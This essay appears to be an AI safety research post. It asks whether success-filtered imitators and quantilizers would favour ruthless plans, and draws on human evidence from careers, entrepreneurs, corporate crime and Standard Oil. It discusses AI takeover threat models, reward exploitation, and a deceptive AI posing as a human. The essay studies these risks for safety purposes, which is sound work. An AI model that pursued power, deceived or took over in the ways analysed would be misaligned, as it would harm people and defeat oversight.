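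The explanation works for gas because people close doors without regard to where the particles are. A count of all possible plans would be a similarly good guide to a planner that ignored whether its plans hurt anyone. Most people consider this, if only because they fear prison, and many murderous plans never occur to them. So even if Bensinger is right about random plans, his count is little evidence about the top 1% of human plans.

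A count of dangerous plans is easier to test when the distribution is explicit. For AI systems that only make predictions, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses the distribution of predictors from which training starts. It groups possible predictors into narrow bands with almost equal error and considers the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, calculated under that distribution. The equivalent for human plans would be the share of ruthless plans among those that are about equally successful, which researchers can at least try to measure.

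### When people write the plans

Bensinger thinks human plans give people a misleading picture of plans in general, because humans have similar values and ways of thinking, which AI systems need not share. In a footnote, he says that when people are optimistic about real-life plans, it is generally because the plans are weak, their makers are human, or both.

If human plans are mostly harmless because they are weak, the dangerous share should rise as plans become more successful. If they are mostly harmless because of what people are like, the share could stay flat or fall. The rest of the evidence about people bears more directly on how this share changes with success than on what would happen with a randomly chosen plan.

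Bensinger expects powerful search processes to find things that act like randomly drawn plans. The AI researcher Quintin Pope disagreed in a reply reproduced under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Human plans also come from search processes, namely evolution and learning, and Pope argued that they are evidence against Bensinger's expectation because they don't look random. Another commenter agreed that the rarity of very ambitious, power-seeking people is evidence about AI, but thought it was weak.

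People have carried out many plans, and none has killed everyone. This record is an extreme case of survivorship bias, because nobody would be alive to record an exception. Smaller disasters are better evidence of how dangerous plans are because they leave survivors.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the human record supports the safety of AI systems that imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, which an advanced imitator would be very unlikely to do.

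Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator would become dangerous anyway. One, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would". An imitator might therefore learn the simpler idea from examples where people did well, and then pursue the goal by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough human effort, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, is easy to tell apart from taking over the world to make sure of success. They also argue that people can't generally recognise optimal plans, so it is unclear how anyone could build a dataset of them.

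Filtering for success goes part of the way toward building such a dataset. The top 1% of human plans are still far from optimal, so the reply holds for a single mild filter. The reply is less reassuring when developers repeatedly train a system on its own best results, because the later examples no longer come from people.

Another of the six arguments is that an imitator might come to see itself as a character in a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation wouldn't know either. The imitator would then be safe because people lack an ability rather than because they are kind. The same limit would prevent it from doing anything else no human knows how to do.

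Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about extinction and doesn't rule out many lesser harms. Many people have lied, blackmailed or seized a country, and a faithful imitator would do such things about as often as the people it copied. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore gives no reason to expect that few of the top 1% of plans are ruthless.

The argument is also weaker if the AI can do things that no human could. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train models on text from a vast number of people and give them tools and fast search. Such a system could also copy itself. People can work together too, but only as fast as they can share ideas by speaking or writing. A person who never tries to control a country might behave differently with a million loyal copies, and there is no historical precedent to show how. *Conditioning Predictive Models*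 (2023), by contrast, sees no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it copies. It suggests having a model predict what people would write in circumstances that have never occurred. The results could surpass the work of any known human, but they would still be something a conceivable human could write.

Real imitators also make mistakes, which a filter for success can magnify. The proof by Cohen and colleagues relies on the fact that even an ideal imitator can't rule out the theory that people act normally until some new event happens and then pursue the reward as effectively as possible. No data from before the event can count against this theory, so it keeps a probability that depends on how complicated it is to state.

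A system trained for reward can exploit that share while staying close to the imitator overall, and more human data makes very little difference. In tests on a real language model, further training did exploit behaviour that the model tended not to rule out. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) describes a more cautious imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask a human what to do. Cohen and Hutter prove that if an event would be unlikely with the human in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is also limited. Cohen and colleagues think this would solve their problem in theory, but they couldn't test it because an exact version is impossible to compute in practice.

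### More capable and more dangerous

Even a perfect imitator would be of limited use if it could only do what an ordinary person does. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. A single sample from a model of good people is very unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution. Filtering more strictly for successful plans makes rare achievements more likely, but it can also make rare disasters more likely.

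The post identifies two sources of danger. One is that the model imitates increasingly capable people, who can do more harm even if they mean well. A brilliant biologist might invent something useful that also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. The other is that the model might produce something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Evidence about people can help measure only the first danger.

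The gain in capability also requires a lot of sampling. Finding a result in the top 1% takes about 100 samples and narrows the choice by only 6.6 bits (log2 of 100). Finding a one-in-a-million result takes about a million samples and narrows it by about 20 bits. According to the post, this kind of sampling probably couldn't compete with training a larger model for longer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how tightening a quantilizer's filter seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is catastrophic and the catastrophic plans all score higher than the rest. They make up 1% of the top 1%, 10% of the top 0.1%, and all of the top 0.01%. A designer who tightens the filter and sees good results at each step could reach the last setting without much warning. There is also no particular reason for a quantilizer to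 build other quantilizers, so a plan to create a new AI could remove the protection altogether.

A stricter filter always weakens the guarantee, because keeping only the top fraction q of plans can multiply the expected harm by up to 1/q. The guarantee also depends on a limit to how much hidden harm a plan can do, as one commenter on the post noted. But the actual harm rises only if plans near the top are more often harmful or do more damage. For example, if the most successful surgeons are also the most careful, imitating the top 1% of them would be safer than imitating surgeons at random. Imitating the top 1% of property developers would be more corrupt than imitating developers at random if the most successful ones bribe more officials.

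### Goals that people have reached and goals that they haven't

Evidence about people can help settle whether human plans are harmless mainly because they are weak. If bribery, threats or power accumulation become steadily more common as success increases, that would favour this explanation, provided researchers can rule out money and other advantages as the cause. If these behaviours don't become more common, the idea that success itself calls for ruthlessness looks doubtful, at least for goals within human reach. Comparing honest and dishonest attempts by people with similar resources can also help estimate the alignment tax on ordinary goals.

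Enough people have founded billion-dollar companies, one of the items on Ngo's list, for researchers to study how they did it. Nobody has taken over the galaxy or gained total control over humanity, so researchers have no successful human plans of those kinds to study. Human records also can't show how an imitator would behave after an error in its model of people, or whether someone with a million copies of themselves would still obey the law.

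Extending a trend from ordinary goals to these extreme ones would be risky. In the tower model, a study of towers of up to 30 bricks would find no killing, but most finished towers of 65 bricks or more involve it. So a low lift for ruthless tactics among the most successful people would be reassuring about an AI that does what people have already done, but much less reassuring about one that builds the first brain emulation. A high lift would be a problem for both, because the filter would already be selecting ruthless plans for goals that people reach every day.

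## Careers followed over time

Career success is one of the everyday goals for which ruthless tactics might be much more common in the most successful plans than in ordinary ones. Psychologists and economists have followed thousands of people from youth into working life, but they have mostly recorded people's traits rather than what they did to get ahead.

In such studies, it matters when researchers measure character. Suppose a survey finds that senior managers are more callous than junior ones. Callous people may have won more promotions, or promotion may have made people callous. The second possibility is serious because power can foster disagreeable behaviour, as Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) point out in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*. Callousness that develops only after a promotion is not evidence about the plans that led to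 the promotion.

If researchers measure character before the career starts, later success can't have caused it. The two could still share a cause, since a rich family could make a child both arrogant and well connected.

### Disagreeable students fourteen years later

Anderson and colleagues ran two studies to test whether selfish, combative and manipulative people, whom psychologists call disagreeable, gain more power at work. They registered an analysis plan for each study in advance, which limits the freedom to try many analyses and report the one that worked.

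The first study followed 457 people who had filled in a personality questionnaire between 1999 and 2008, as undergraduates or business students at three US universities. In 2018, on average 14 years later, they described their power at work by rating seven statements such as "I have influence over important decisions" and three about control over subordinates, such as being able to punish or reward them. They also gave their level in the organisation's hierarchy, which the researchers divided by the total number of levels. The researchers combined the three measures into a single power score.

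The second study followed 214 other former students. To guard against boasting, it also collected ratings from 540 of their coworkers, two to four for each person. These largely agreed with the former students' ratings of themselves.

Disagreeable students did not end up with more power. Students who were one standard deviation more disagreeable than others later had 0.045 standard deviations more power in the first study (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14) and 0.02 more in the second (−0.12 to 0.15), and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Students who were one standard deviation more extraverted, meaning more sociable, energetic and assertive, later had 0.25 standard deviations more power in the first study and 0.24 more in the second.

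Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones. The result was much the same for men and women and in large and small organisations, and disagreeable people had no significant advantage even in workplaces that participants described as harsh and selfish. This fits the older *Personality and leadership* (2002), which pooled 73 samples and found a correlation with leadership of 0.31 for extraversion and 0.08 for agreeableness, so leaders were, if anything, slightly more agreeable than other people.

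The second study also suggests why disagreeableness made no difference. Participants and their coworkers rated 35 workplace behaviours, which fell into four groups: intimidating people, building alliances with influential people, caring about others, and being good at the job. People who did more of any of these tended to have more power. Disagreeable people intimidated others more (a correlation of 0.22) but were less caring and generous (−0.23). The researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreeableness raised power by 0.11 standard deviations through intimidation and lowered it by 0.16 through being less generous. Christopher Soto, one of the researchers, told Koldas (2020), in *Who Gets Ahead in the Workplace?*, that disagreeable people who rely on aggression harm their own interests.

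The trait had no lift, but intimidation, one of the tactics that go with it, might have some. Intimidating behaviour correlated with power at 0.21. If both follow a normal curve, the most intimidating 10% of people would make up about 23% of the most powerful 1%, a lift of 2.3. Building alliances with influential people correlated with power at 0.49, and by the same calculation the 10% who do it most would make up about half of the most powerful 1%. Building alliances is closer to power accumulation than to ruthlessness, and the researchers call it "political" without implying manipulation.

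These correlations are weaker evidence than the result for personality, because the researchers measured behaviour in 2018, at the same time as power. People may intimidate their colleagues because their rank already lets them get away with it, and senior people find it easier to make influential friends. Coworkers may also credit a powerful colleague with good qualities in general. Their ratings of alliance-building, caring and competence correlated with one another at 0.58 on average, which is high for such different kinds of behaviour.

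### What an average can hide

An average effect of zero for personality doesn't rule out a concentration of disagreeable people at the top. If their careers are more varied, they could be over-represented among both the most and the least powerful, like the risky plans in the earlier normal-curve example. If the most disagreeable 10% of people had the same average power as everyone else, but their results were spread 30% more widely, the correlation between disagreeableness and power would be about zero, yet this group would make up about 31% of the most powerful 1%. The researchers' check on moderately disagreeable people wouldn't detect this, because it also compares averages.

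Anderson and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could compare the spread of power among the most disagreeable tenth of participants with the spread among everyone else. That tenth includes about 67 people across the two studies, which is enough to detect a 30% difference in spread.

The very top is harder to study because only about seven of the 671 people are in the top 1%. Even if disagreeable people were no more likely than others to get there, there would be a 15% chance that two or more of those seven came from the most disagreeable tenth. The power score also can't separate great success from moderate success. Since rank is a person's level divided by the number of levels, the head of a ten-person firm gets the same rank score as the head of a multinational. People in larger organisations had slightly lower power scores.

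All the participants had attended selective universities. Only about a third of the people the researchers reached for the first study completed the survey, though their personalities did not differ from those of the rest. The first study also excluded the self-employed and anyone else working in an organisation with fewer than five employees, so its results leave out people who had left a job to start a company that small.

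### Teenage rule-breakers who founded companies

In *Smart and Illicit*, Levine and Rubinstein (2016) studied people who start companies. They used a US government survey that began in 1979 with 12,686 people aged 15 to 22 and followed them for more than thirty years.

In 1980, the survey asked about delinquency, and Levine and Rubinstein built an index of illicit activity from 20 of the answers. Seventeen are about acts such as shoplifting, damaging property, fighting at school, threatening or assaulting someone, using force to get things, gambling, and taking or selling drugs. The other three are about contact with the police, such as being stopped or charged. The index thus covers rule-breaking and coercion but little deception. It also relies on young people admitting what they had done.

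Many self-employed people are carpenters, truck drivers or mechanics who work alone, and most are not entrepreneurs in the usual sense, so Levine and Rubinstein looked at owners of incorporated businesses. Incorporation brings extra fees and paperwork, but it limits the owner's losses if the business fails, which suits people who plan large or risky investments. Owners usually incorporate at the start. Among periods of self-employment that ended with an incorporated business, 85% had begun with one. Incorporation is therefore a better sign of what kind of business someone planned than of how well it did.

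Owners of incorporated businesses had broken more rules as teenagers. Their average score on the index was 0.2 standard deviations higher than that of salaried workers, and the owners of unincorporated businesses were halfway between. The answers to single questions can be turned into lifts:

| Reported in 1980 | All workers | Owners of incorporated businesses | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used force to obtain something | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
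| Stopped by the police | 19% | 26% | 1.4 |
| Stole something worth $50 or less | 21% | 26% | 1.2 |

The most coercive of these acts has the highest lift, but 92% of the owners had never done it. People who spent more years as owners count for more in these figures, so the results partly reflect whose businesses lasted.

Some of this lift could come from other differences between owners and employees. Men are 72% of the owners and 53% of all workers, a lift of about 1.4. A shared cause can't give a behaviour more lift than it has itself, so the fact that men fight more and own more companies can't fully explain the lift of 2 for using force, though it could explain nearly all of the other two lifts. Owners also came from richer families, and several advantages together could explain more than any one alone.

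Levine and Rubinstein adjusted for many such differences, including gender, race, self-esteem and scores on a US military aptitude test. After these adjustments, a teenager whose index was one standard deviation higher had about 13% higher odds of later owning an incorporated business rather than having a salaried job.

This average combines very different results for people with high and low test scores. In a version of the analysis that also adjusts for family background, the same increase in the index raised the odds by about 30% for someone at the 90th percentile of the aptitude test and made almost no difference for someone at the 10th. An extra $100,000 a year in family income had a larger effect, raising the odds by more than 55%.

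Earnings are a better test of success than starting a company. Levine and Rubinstein studied white men in full-time work and compared each man's earnings before and after he moved between a salaried job and his own business. They called men "smart and illicit" if they scored above average on both the aptitude test and the index. When these men moved into incorporated businesses, their typical gain was about $7,000 a year, or 12% of what similar men earned in salaried jobs, compared with $716, or 1%, for all other men.

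Men in the top quarter of test scores who had broken few rules as teenagers gained nothing from the move, so the low scores of many of the other men do not explain the difference. The smart and illicit men typically lost about $1,900 a year when they set up unincorporated businesses, so their advantage in running companies did not extend to self-employment in general.

Levine and Rubinstein don't treat these gains as the effect of incorporating a business, because people choose whether to incorporate. They also checked for survivorship bias. Owners whose businesses fail go back to salaried work, so the data include more years from successful businesses. When they gave every period of self-employment the same weight, however long it lasted, the average gain among all owners of incorporated businesses fell from about $14,100 to $12,300.

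The $7,000 is a gain at the median, so it describes a typical founder rather than an exceptional one. Levine and Rubinstein also looked at high earners. At the 90th percentile, owners of incorporated businesses earned almost $130,000 a year more than salaried workers at the same percentile. The gap shrinks to less than $20,000 when comparing the same person's earnings in each kind of work, so most of it reflects who becomes an owner. But these figures compare owners with employees, so they don't show how many of the richest owners had been delinquent.

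It is also unclear what the index measures. Levine and Rubinstein (2014), in *Successful entrepreneurs are often those who engage in more aggressive, illicit and risky activities*, interpreted it as a sign of both bending the rules and taking risks. If risk-taking mainly explained the link with entrepreneurship, many of the rule-breakers should also have failed badly. The later paper warns against treating the index as a measure of risk tolerance alone. When the survey asked people in 2006 how they would price an item with a risky future value, their answers were not strongly linked to the index. However, this was only one hypothetical question, asked 26 years after the delinquency questions.

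The survey didn't record how anyone ran a company, and a man who shoplifted at 16 may deal honestly with his customers at 40. The findings therefore support the idea that rule-breakers are over-represented among founders, but not the stronger claim that rule-breaking plans are over-represented among successful businesses.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two research teams' findings on whether nasty people get ahead can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Owners of incorporated businesses account for only about 1.5% of the years of work in the survey, so a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them and everyone else produces a correlation of only about 0.02 across all workers. This is well within the range that Anderson and colleagues found for disagreeableness and power. The correlation can therefore be close to zero even if one small group of successful people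 is twice as likely as others to have used force.

Employees and founders also depend on other people in different ways. Employees need the goodwill of colleagues and bosses to win promotion, and disagreeable people's lack of generosity seemed to hurt them there. Founders have no boss to impress, and although they need customers, lenders and staff, they can often replace someone they have alienated. This might explain why rule-breakers do better as owners than as employees, although neither study tested it.

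The traits also differ, since disagreeableness is mostly about how people treat others and much of the illicit index is about ignoring rules. Someone can be pleasant to everyone and still sell drugs. If rule-breaking is more common in successful plans than in ordinary ones and rudeness isn't, a system that learned from successful plans could become more willing to break rules without seeming any less friendly.

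### Psychopathic traits, rank and pay

A larger body of research covers psychopathic traits, which include boldness, meanness and a lack of restraint. Most people with some of these traits are not criminals. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 samples in a 2019 meta-analysis. According to Medical Brief's *Concern over psycho executives overblown*, people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective in the role. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths".

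Men with psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and were rated as more effective, while women with the same traits were no more likely to become leaders and were rated as less effective. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, conclude that people sometimes reward men for behaviour that they punish in women. Combining results for men and women can therefore hide an advantage that only men have.

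The advantage also depends on what counts as becoming a leader. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* notes that the meta-analysis linked psychopathic traits to the number of leadership positions people had held, but not to whether their peers saw them as informal leaders. Psychopathic people may be good at obtaining titles even when others wouldn't choose to follow them.

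Links between psychopathic traits and success tend to be weak. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* describes a survey of 3,388 people, with a particular focus on leadership, in which most associations were small or at best medium-sized. Whether the link is positive or negative can also depend on the kind of success. *Professional Career and Psychopathic Traits* mentions a large national survey in which people with more psychopathic traits had lower household incomes.

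Even weak correlations can change the mix of people at the top. Suppose that psychopathic traits had a correlation of 0.1 with the number of leadership positions held and −0.1 with income, and that the traits were jointly normal with each outcome. The most psychopathic 10% of people would then make up about 15% of the top 1% by leadership positions (a lift of 1.5), but about 6% of the top 1% by income (a lift of 0.6). Selecting successful careers by leadership positions would therefore give a different mix of people than selecting them by income.

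The meta-analysis also found that people with moderate levels of psychopathic traits got better ratings as leaders than people with low or high levels. This is some evidence that extreme psychopaths are not concentrated among the best leaders. But these are again average ratings, and subordinates may give low ratings to an unpleasant boss who gets good results.

Dark traits differ in how they relate to success. Spurk, Keller and Hirschi (2016), in *Do bad guys get ahead or fall behind?*, surveyed 793 German employees early in their careers. They measured narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends), and adjusted for education, working hours and similar differences. More narcissistic employees had higher salaries. More Machiavellian employees were more likely to have a leadership position and were more satisfied with their careers. More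 psychopathic employees did worse on all three outcomes.

The link between Machiavellianism and leadership is the most relevant part of this study, because Machiavellianism is the closest of the three traits to planned deception. It is still a trait, though, and the researchers measured it at the same time as people's jobs. Early-career employees also haven't had time to reach the top few per cent of any profession. The result for psychopathy is less certain than it looks, because *Professional Career and Psychopathic Traits* describes the same study as finding no relationship between psychopathy and either salary or leadership position. The negative result may depend on which other differences the analysis adjusts for.

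Such adjustments make sense for a study of causes but can mislead readers about who succeeds. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders and that their extraversion explains this. Even if extraversion explains the whole advantage, narcissists are still over-represented among leaders. The meta-analysis also found that they were no more effective than other leaders.

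*Aspects of psychopathic personality relate to lower subjective and objective professional success* (Eisenbarth et al., 2022) comes closer to following people over time. It used a survey of 2,969 people that, according to PsyPost's *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with lower occupational prestige* (2022), was representative of New Zealand's population. People who were more coldhearted had less prestigious occupations, both at the time of the survey and a year later, even after adjustments for age, gender and education. Self-centred and impulsive people did too, but this link disappeared after the adjustments. Bold people were more satisfied with their jobs.

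A year is too short to follow a career, and many participants had already worked for a long time when the survey measured their personalities. Occupational prestige is also a poor measure of who reaches the very top, because it is scored by occupation. A ruthless lawyer who runs a huge firm gets the same score as an honest one who barely makes a living.

The most recent research is a meta-analysis described by Hedrih (2026) in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*. It found that psychopathic employees do their tasks less well, help their organisations less beyond their formal duties, and do more to harm them. Poor performance makes promotion less likely where bosses can see it, but these employees could still be promoted by other means, such as taking credit for a colleague's work.

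Some reviewers are more positive about dark traits. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?* links them with creativity and says they can help people get ahead. Its evidence on career success includes the German survey by Spurk and colleagues, in which narcissism and Machiavellianism had some advantages and psychopathy had none. Grouping the three traits under one label therefore makes the evidence seem more consistent than it is.

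People with dark traits also choose different work. The University of Copenhagen's *Dark personality levels relate to people's job interests and chosen careers* (2026) describes research in which people with a stronger general tendency to put their own interests first were less interested in social and creative jobs. If many of these jobs pay badly, selfish people could be over-represented among high earners without having any advantage over their colleagues.

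A direct test of the top 1% would need a measure of character from youth and enough people to examine the highest earners separately. The Swedish study of military test scores and later earnings could detect a plateau in cognitive ability near the top of the pay scale because it had scores from youth and enough high earners. Linking youth convictions to tax records could similarly show whether rule-breakers are over-represented among the highest earners. It could also show whether they are over-represented among the lowest earners, as they should be if breaking rules mainly makes earnings more unequal. However, convictions would miss anyone who was never caught, and people who are good at avoiding punishment may be the most successful.

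## Law-breaking and aggression among successful firms

Records from courts, regulators and newspapers sometimes show how a company was run, because they document particular acts, such as fixing prices or threatening a debtor. Levine and Rubinstein's data on company founders didn't include this information.

### Crimes that follow success

In *Why "good" firms do bad things* (2010), Mishina, Dykes and colleagues studied manufacturers in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to *Doing Well by Doing Bad* in strategy+business, they searched newspapers, documents from the US stock-market regulator (the SEC) and sources such as the newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter. They found almost 500 illegal incidents at 194 firms between 1990 and 1999, about one per firm every four years. The offences included environmental violations, anticompetitive conduct, false claims and fraud.

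The researchers used return on assets (profit relative to what the firm owns) to judge whether each firm had exceeded its own aspirations, and share price to judge whether it had exceeded outsiders' expectations. Firms that exceeded either were more likely to break the law. Exceeding outsiders' expectations had a stronger effect on prominent firms, meaning those on Fortune magazine's list of most admired companies.

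The study shows when firms break the law, but not what share of the most successful 1% do, so its results don't show how much more common law-breaking is among them. It measures performance against each firm's aspirations, which a mediocre firm beats in an unusually good year and a hugely profitable firm doesn't beat in a normal one.

The researchers propose that success can lead to crime, and their evidence doesn't show that crime produced the success. *Sustaining Success* (Mishina, Dykes and colleagues, 2016) describes three ways success could have this effect. Good results raise expectations that no firm can meet forever, so managers come to see ordinary results as losses and take risks to avoid them. Unexpected profits can also feel like a gambler's winnings, which are easier to put at risk. Finally, a long run of success can convince managers that nothing will go wrong.

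If this is right, the law-breaking firms would have done just as well up to that point without their crimes. But some of the offences could have raised profits. A firm that secretly fixed prices for three years before anyone noticed might look like a successful firm that later turned to crime, when the price-fixing had been producing its profits. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they know when each offence began.

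How much crime a sample of successful plans contains also depends on where the plans end. Crimes that a firm commits after reaching the top of its industry aren't part of a plan to get there, but they are part of a plan to get there and stay for ten years. An AI system that learned from the full histories of successful firms would learn from those crimes too, even if they had contributed nothing to the firms' rise.

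### Threats by high-status banks

*Status and Corporate Illegality* (Krishnan and Kozhikode, 2015) examines coercion, which few corporate studies measure. Some Indian banks and the agents they hired recovered bad loans by threatening, humiliating or physically abusing borrowers and their families. India's Banking Ombudsman publishes the number of customer complaints about such treatment by each bank. The study used the 2005 to 2009 figures for all 82 commercial banks operating in the country.

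A bank's status score depended on its business connections. Many of India's 500 largest listed companies name their preferred bankers in their annual reports, and a bank scored highly if it shared such clients with other well-connected banks. Each extra point of status predicted about 10% more harassment complaints the following year. A difference of one standard deviation (15 points) would predict more than four times as many complaints.

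Some of this probably reflects size, because large banks tend to have higher status and also more borrowers who might complain. In their main analysis, Krishnan and Kozhikode attributed the overlap between status and size to status. They report that the results were consistent when they attributed it to size instead. In a third version, they divided complaints by the logarithm of the number of employees, but this corrects only weakly for size. A bank with 100,000 employees has a hundred times as many as one with 1,000, but the logarithm of that number is only 1.7 times as large.

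The link between status and harassment was somewhat weaker at banks whose corporate clients had better reputations for social responsibility, and stronger at banks whose loans were going bad. With an average decline in loan quality, an extra point of status predicted about 11% more complaints, and with a much steeper decline it predicted 15% more. The US manufacturers, by contrast, broke the law more often when they were doing better than expected. Fear of losing a high position could explain both patterns, which would again mean that success came before the ruthless tactic.

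High-status banks harassed borrowers more, but this doesn't seem to have protected their positions. In a further analysis, banks that harassed borrowers lost a significant amount of status the following year. The study uses status as its measure of success and doesn't measure how much money the threats recovered, so harassment may have brought in money even as the banks lost connections.

### Offences that nobody detects

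Both studies count only detected offences. If people watch successful firms more closely, those firms will look more criminal than they are.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001, when its client Enron, an energy company, failed in an accounting scandal. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors, along with journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices, had strong reasons to look for old frauds.

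The researchers looked only at frauds that had begun before the scandal, so the extra scrutiny couldn't have deterred them. They assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other firms, and supported this by comparing the two groups' accounts and past offences. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. The normal chance of detection is then the rate of exposed fraud at other firms divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients. For example, if fraud was exposed at 1% of other firms and 3% of Andersen's former clients, the normal chance of detection would be one in three.

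One in three is in fact their best estimate, with a confidence interval of 24% to 45%. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true figure is lower. They estimate that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, mostly by misleading investors. (Nearly all such cases end in settlements, so these are alleged frauds.)

Uneven detection can create a lift where none exists. Suppose that 10% of firms commit fraud, whether successful or not, and that a tenth of all firms are successful. If investigators catch 60% of the frauds at successful firms and 30% of those elsewhere, they catch a third overall, as in the estimate by Dyck and colleagues. The record then shows fraud at 6% of successful firms and 3.3% of all firms, a lift of 1.8. If successful firms instead hire better lawyers and hide their frauds more skilfully, the record will understate their share of fraud.

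Some evidence suggests that fraud is more likely to be detected at large firms. From 1998 to 2000, larger companies were more likely to have a fraud that an auditor exposed or that led to SEC action. But on one of two standard scores for spotting manipulated accounts, they looked less suspicious than smaller ones.

Newspapers write more about admired companies, so offences by prominent manufacturers could also have been detected more often. This could explain part of the results for those firms, but probably not all of them. Mishina and colleagues report that prominence seemed to deter crime when firms did worse than expected. Extra press coverage alone should have increased recorded offences in those years too. For the Indian banks, Krishnan and Kozhikode checked whether customers complained more about high-status banks in general. The link remained after they adjusted for complaints about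 unrelated matters, such as deposits.

In the Andersen study, companies with higher profit margins had accounts that looked less suspicious and faced fewer lawsuits for securities fraud. This doesn't contradict the study of manufacturers, because a firm can be much more profitable than its rivals without beating its own targets. False accounts may be especially common among struggling firms, which have losses to hide, while other offences are more common among firms that are doing well, so a single figure for "corporate crime" would hide the difference.

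Fraud also doesn't seem to benefit the companies that commit it. Using earlier research, Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud loses a company an average of 25% of its share value if it is exposed and 11% if it isn't. Part of the 25% loss may only correct a price that the fraud had inflated. But the managers who decide to commit fraud often own few of the shares and can gain even if the company loses, so a fraudulent plan might still rank highly as a plan for a manager's career.

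### Chief executives with big wins and big losses

Narcissistic chief executives, who have an inflated but fragile view of themselves and need admiration, have more variable results. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (2024) credits a 2007 study by Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick with starting a large body of research on them.

Chatterjee and Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. The more narcissistic ones changed strategy more and bought more and larger companies. Their firms had bigger wins and bigger losses, but did no better or worse on average than other firms.

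Narcissists should therefore be over-represented among the heads of both the best and the worst computer companies, although selecting firms by expected success should not favour them. Their firms' results also varied more from year to year, so ranking firms by a ten-year average would probably reduce this over-representation.

Narcissism isn't a ruthless tactic, and the study didn't record whether these executives lied or broke rules. Its findings are more relevant to power accumulation, since buying other companies is a direct way to gain control of resources. In this industry, the leaders who bought more companies had more varied results, but not better ones overall.

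### How Standard Oil gained its monopoly

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil is probably the most famous firm that people believe succeeded by ruthlessness. In 1870 it did about 10% of US oil refining. By 1879, Standard and its allies did 90% or more. The US Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911.

In the popular account, Standard destroyed its rivals by *predatory pricing*, selling oil below cost in one town after another until the local competitors went bankrupt, then raising prices again. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, argued that this would have been foolish. A company with 75% of a market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so if everyone has the same costs, it also loses three times as much in a price war. Its rivals can close their plants and reopen them when prices recover. Even if they go bankrupt, someone else can buy the plants. Buying the rivals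 at the start would be cheaper and would bring in monopoly profits at once.

A company also needs a source of profits to pay for a price war, and in 1870 Standard had no monopoly to provide them. Predatory pricing therefore can't explain how it first became dominant.

McGee then read the record of the government's case, more than 11,000 pages of testimony and exhibits. He found that Standard had bought 123 refineries, often keeping the former owners as managers and making them shareholders. David Reighard sold Standard three refineries. For the last two, which had cost $400,000 to $500,000 in total, he received about $1.27 million, nearly all of it in certificates of ownership in Standard. McGee found no refiner that Standard had driven out by predatory pricing, and fewer than ten small oil dealers whose sale or disappearance seemed related to price cuts.

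Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, replies that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, which is the only way to show that it didn't sell below cost. When a former employee described a price war and a current employee denied it, McGee often treated the denial as conclusive. Leslie points to a later study by the economists James Dalton and Louis Esposito, who reread the same record and found several cases of sales below cost. In one, a Standard manager had acknowledged selling at a loss in Minnesota for most of 1903 and 1904. According to a 1907 government report that McGee didn't mention, Standard's local company in St Louis cut prices so far in 1896 that a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon became a loss of 1.3 cents.

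McGee also leaves out the effect on other rivals. Leslie suggests that Standard could have sold below cost partly to show potential competitors that they would lose money. A price war that costs more than buying one rival may still be profitable if it deters ten others. Buying rivals at high prices instead encourages people like Reighard to build refineries to sell to the monopolist.

Price wars could also force a rival to cooperate. In Boston, Standard's price war with a company called Cornplanter ended when the two agreed to share the market. Within days, the price of oil rose from 6.5 to 10 cents. McGee took the agreement as evidence against predatory pricing, but Leslie points out that a price war can be a way to get such an agreement.

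Leslie has the stronger argument on whether Standard ever sold below cost. But these episodes come from the 1890s and 1900s, and Standard already controlled refining by 1879. They are therefore much stronger evidence that Standard used coercion to protect its monopoly than that coercive pricing created it.

*Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (Granitz and Klein, 1996) explains the 1870s differently. New refineries were easy to build, so a monopoly in refining alone would have attracted competitors. Railways were much harder to build, and those that carried oil formed a cartel, an agreement to share the traffic and keep prices high. But each railway could gain by secretly cutting its rates to win more business.

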